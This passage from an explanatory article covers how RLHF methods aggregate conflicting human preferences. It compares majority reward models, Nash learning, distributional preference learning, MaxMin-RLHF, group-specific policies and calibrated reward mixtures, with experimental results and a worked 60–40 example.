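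Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of a single reward can grow exponentially with $k$ under such a constraint. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this and achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee. It searches for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average, so in the last example it would favour X. But it still follows majorities, so with fully consistent raters and no KL constraint, it would always give B in the 60–40 example.

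All of this assumes that inconsistent answers indicate a weak preference. A careless rater with strong views would look indifferent. The bounds also assume the same $k$ for everyone. Asking each person several questions helps, because a method could then use the pattern in that person's answers.

### Detecting disagreement that nobody recorded

Developers often don't know which hidden differences their data contains. The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, fits a range of possible rewards to each response. In one version, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for every response, and the loss when someone prefers $a$ to $b$ is

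$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single 60–40 result fixes only the ratio inside the brackets. Comparisons with many other responses are necessary to separate a small difference in the means from a wide spread. The spread represents disagreement, so it does not vanish with more data.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged how helpful a response was and others how harmless. They measured $r^2$, the share of the variation in reward that the responses themselves explain. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The drop revealed the two standards even though the model was not given labels for them. A second version, which predicts probabilities for a fixed set of rewards, gave lower values (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41),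 so a developer should compare $r^2$ between datasets rather than interpret a single value on its own.

The spread can also affect which response ranks higher. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The second version did so 32% of the time when it ranked responses by their mean score, but only 13% when it used a pessimistic score near the bottom of each response's range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66% with either ranking method, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. A pessimistic score works well when a strong objection should count as a veto, but it would also penalise the reply that draws on faith if some people strongly disliked that reply.

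### Ways of combining the answers

In the 60–40 example with strengths of preference, the outcome depends heavily on the rule used to combine preferences. To produce the table, the developer would have to know what each group values, and could not learn this from comparisons alone.

| Policy | Share of A | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Average value | People who get their preferred response |
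|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice | 0% | 1.10 | 0 | 0.66 | 60% |
| Highest average value | 100% | 1.00 | 10 | 4.60 | 40% |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 11% | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 58% |
| Mixture in proportion to preferences | 40% | 1.06 | 4.00 | 2.24 | 52% |
| Separate responses for each group | 0% or 100% | 1.10 | 10 | 4.66 | 100% |

**One reward for everyone.** Fitting one reward model to all raters' answers is the simplest option because it needs no information about the raters, and pooling many answers corrects random mistakes. With consistent raters, it leads to the outcome in the first row of the table. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on two groups of users with different tastes, simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When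 the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 72% and 42%, so the model's predictions for the minority were worse than chance.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose maximising the score of whichever group scores lowest. Their algorithm first sorts raters into groups by assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts their answers, refitting the models and repeating. At each step of policy training, it then finds the group with the lowest score and updates the policy to raise that score. The table below gives the trained policies' win rates against the original model, Tulu 2 7B, with GPT-4 judging on behalf of each group.

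| Method | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 and 60.0 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 57.8 and 55.6 |
| One reward, groups of equal size | 56.0 and 52.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 55.9 and 52.6 |
| One reward, first group ten times as large | 55.1 and 45.1 | 54.0 and 46.0 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

The large gap to the last row overstates the benefit, because MaxMin-RLHF was trained on groups of equal size. Compared with a single reward also trained on equal groups, it raised the worse-off group's win rate by 1 to 6 points. The test used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, so one response could satisfy both groups. The single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive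 and short.

When the groups' wishes conflict, the rule can lead to poor results. In the 60–40 example, it chooses A only 11% of the time, because it helps the 40 people only until they are as well off as the other 60. It would do the same if the second group had one member.

The result also depends on the zero point and scale of each group's rewards, which comparisons cannot determine. Measuring each group's gain over its less preferred response lowers the share of A to 1%, and also scaling each group's values to run from 0 to 1 raises it to 50%. A developer therefore has to choose a zero point for the learned rewards before "worst-off" has a meaning.

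**Separate rewards for groups or individuals.** Giving each group its own response yields the highest average value in the example, but it requires knowing which group a user belongs to and having enough comparisons from that group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) covers users who belong to several overlapping groups, such as parents who work from home. Its algorithm keeps one policy per group and serves each user a weighted mixture of the policies for that user's groups. With enough comparisons, it achieves the distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, measured against the best fixed policy for that group. The statistical error for a group depends on the number of comparisons from that group, so reaching the same error for a group with 5% of users takes ten times as many comparisons across all users as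 it does for a group with 50%.

The researchers tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They trained on one simulated comparison per person, generated from the ratings, and measured value using the ratings of people held out from training. For the worst-served of six groups, the distortion averaged 1.08 with the group-based policy and 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population. Serving each coffee equally often, which requires no training, gave a distortion of 1.12, so Nash learning left the worst-served group worse off than no training. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings, which may favour their method.

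Existing reward models do not yet predict individual users' preferences reliably. On the lifestyle questions of *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version of the InternLM2 reward model correctly predicted 72% of users' preferences, and the 20-billion-parameter version 67%, so a larger model does not solve the problem by itself. Personalisation can also create echo chambers by giving everyone what they already like. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives this risk as one reason to keep the number of reward functions small.

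**A policy that reproduces the distribution of views.** Halpern and colleagues train several weighted reward functions without trying to identify groups of people. For every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that rank one response higher should match the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer response B to response A, functions with 60% of the weight should rank B higher. Developers would then train one policy per function and draw a policy at random for each request, show users several answers, or let them choose.

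To build the set, the program trains each new reward model on the error left by the earlier ones, then adjusts the weights. On four datasets, three of them with human ratings, two to four reward models matched the observed shares better than any single function that only ranks the responses. That benchmark is easy to beat because a function that always prefers B is wrong by 40 percentage points when 60% of people prefer B, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict the 60% exactly. The advantage of several functions would appear in the policies trained on them, because each function can be confident without overriding the others. The researchers compared how the functions ranked sampled responses and found distinct preferences, but did not train the policies.

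The set can match people's preferences on every pair of responses and still misrepresent their favourites. Suppose half of all people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would in a population where all six possible rankings were equally common. But nobody in the first population likes B best, while a third of people in the second do. Collecting rankings of more than two responses would distinguish the two populations.

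When each person gets one answer, a mixture also gives fewer people the response they prefer than the majority choice does. In the 60–40 example, 52% receive their preferred response, compared with 60% if everyone receives B. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that infers which population shares are consistent with the comparisons and aligns the policy in proportion to them. The method also has a setting that shifts the policy towards the response that beats all others head to head.

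### Choosing a rule for a given use

Better data can show how evenly people divide, whether their views are stable and perhaps how strongly they hold them, but it can't settle whether a minority's strong preference should outweigh a majority's weak one. Most readers would probably accept a small inconvenience to richer students so that poorer ones learn about the grant. But giving strong preferences more weight also gives more influence to anyone with extreme views, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous.

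The right rule also depends on what the answer is for. A public notice has one text for all its readers, so someone must choose a version, and majority choice at least has a familiar justification. A tool that suggests story ideas can sample from many tastes, because a user who dislikes one idea can ask for another. A private assistant can follow its user's preferences about tone or diet, but if it adapts its account of a political dispute in the same way, it may give two users different facts. For highly contested subjects, Halpern and colleagues think it is often safer to give a neutral answer or refuse than to mirror the population's views, though they note that neutral wording can hide its own slant.

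Someone must also decide whose preferences count. Ratings from a company's current customers represent those customers, and in the college example, the students with the most at stake were a minority of them. Weighting the groups equally would change the result, but comparing responses cannot determine what the weights should be.

Sometimes a new response makes the choice unnecessary. The college chatbot could mention the grant in one sentence, which would take most students a few seconds to read, and then answer the question.
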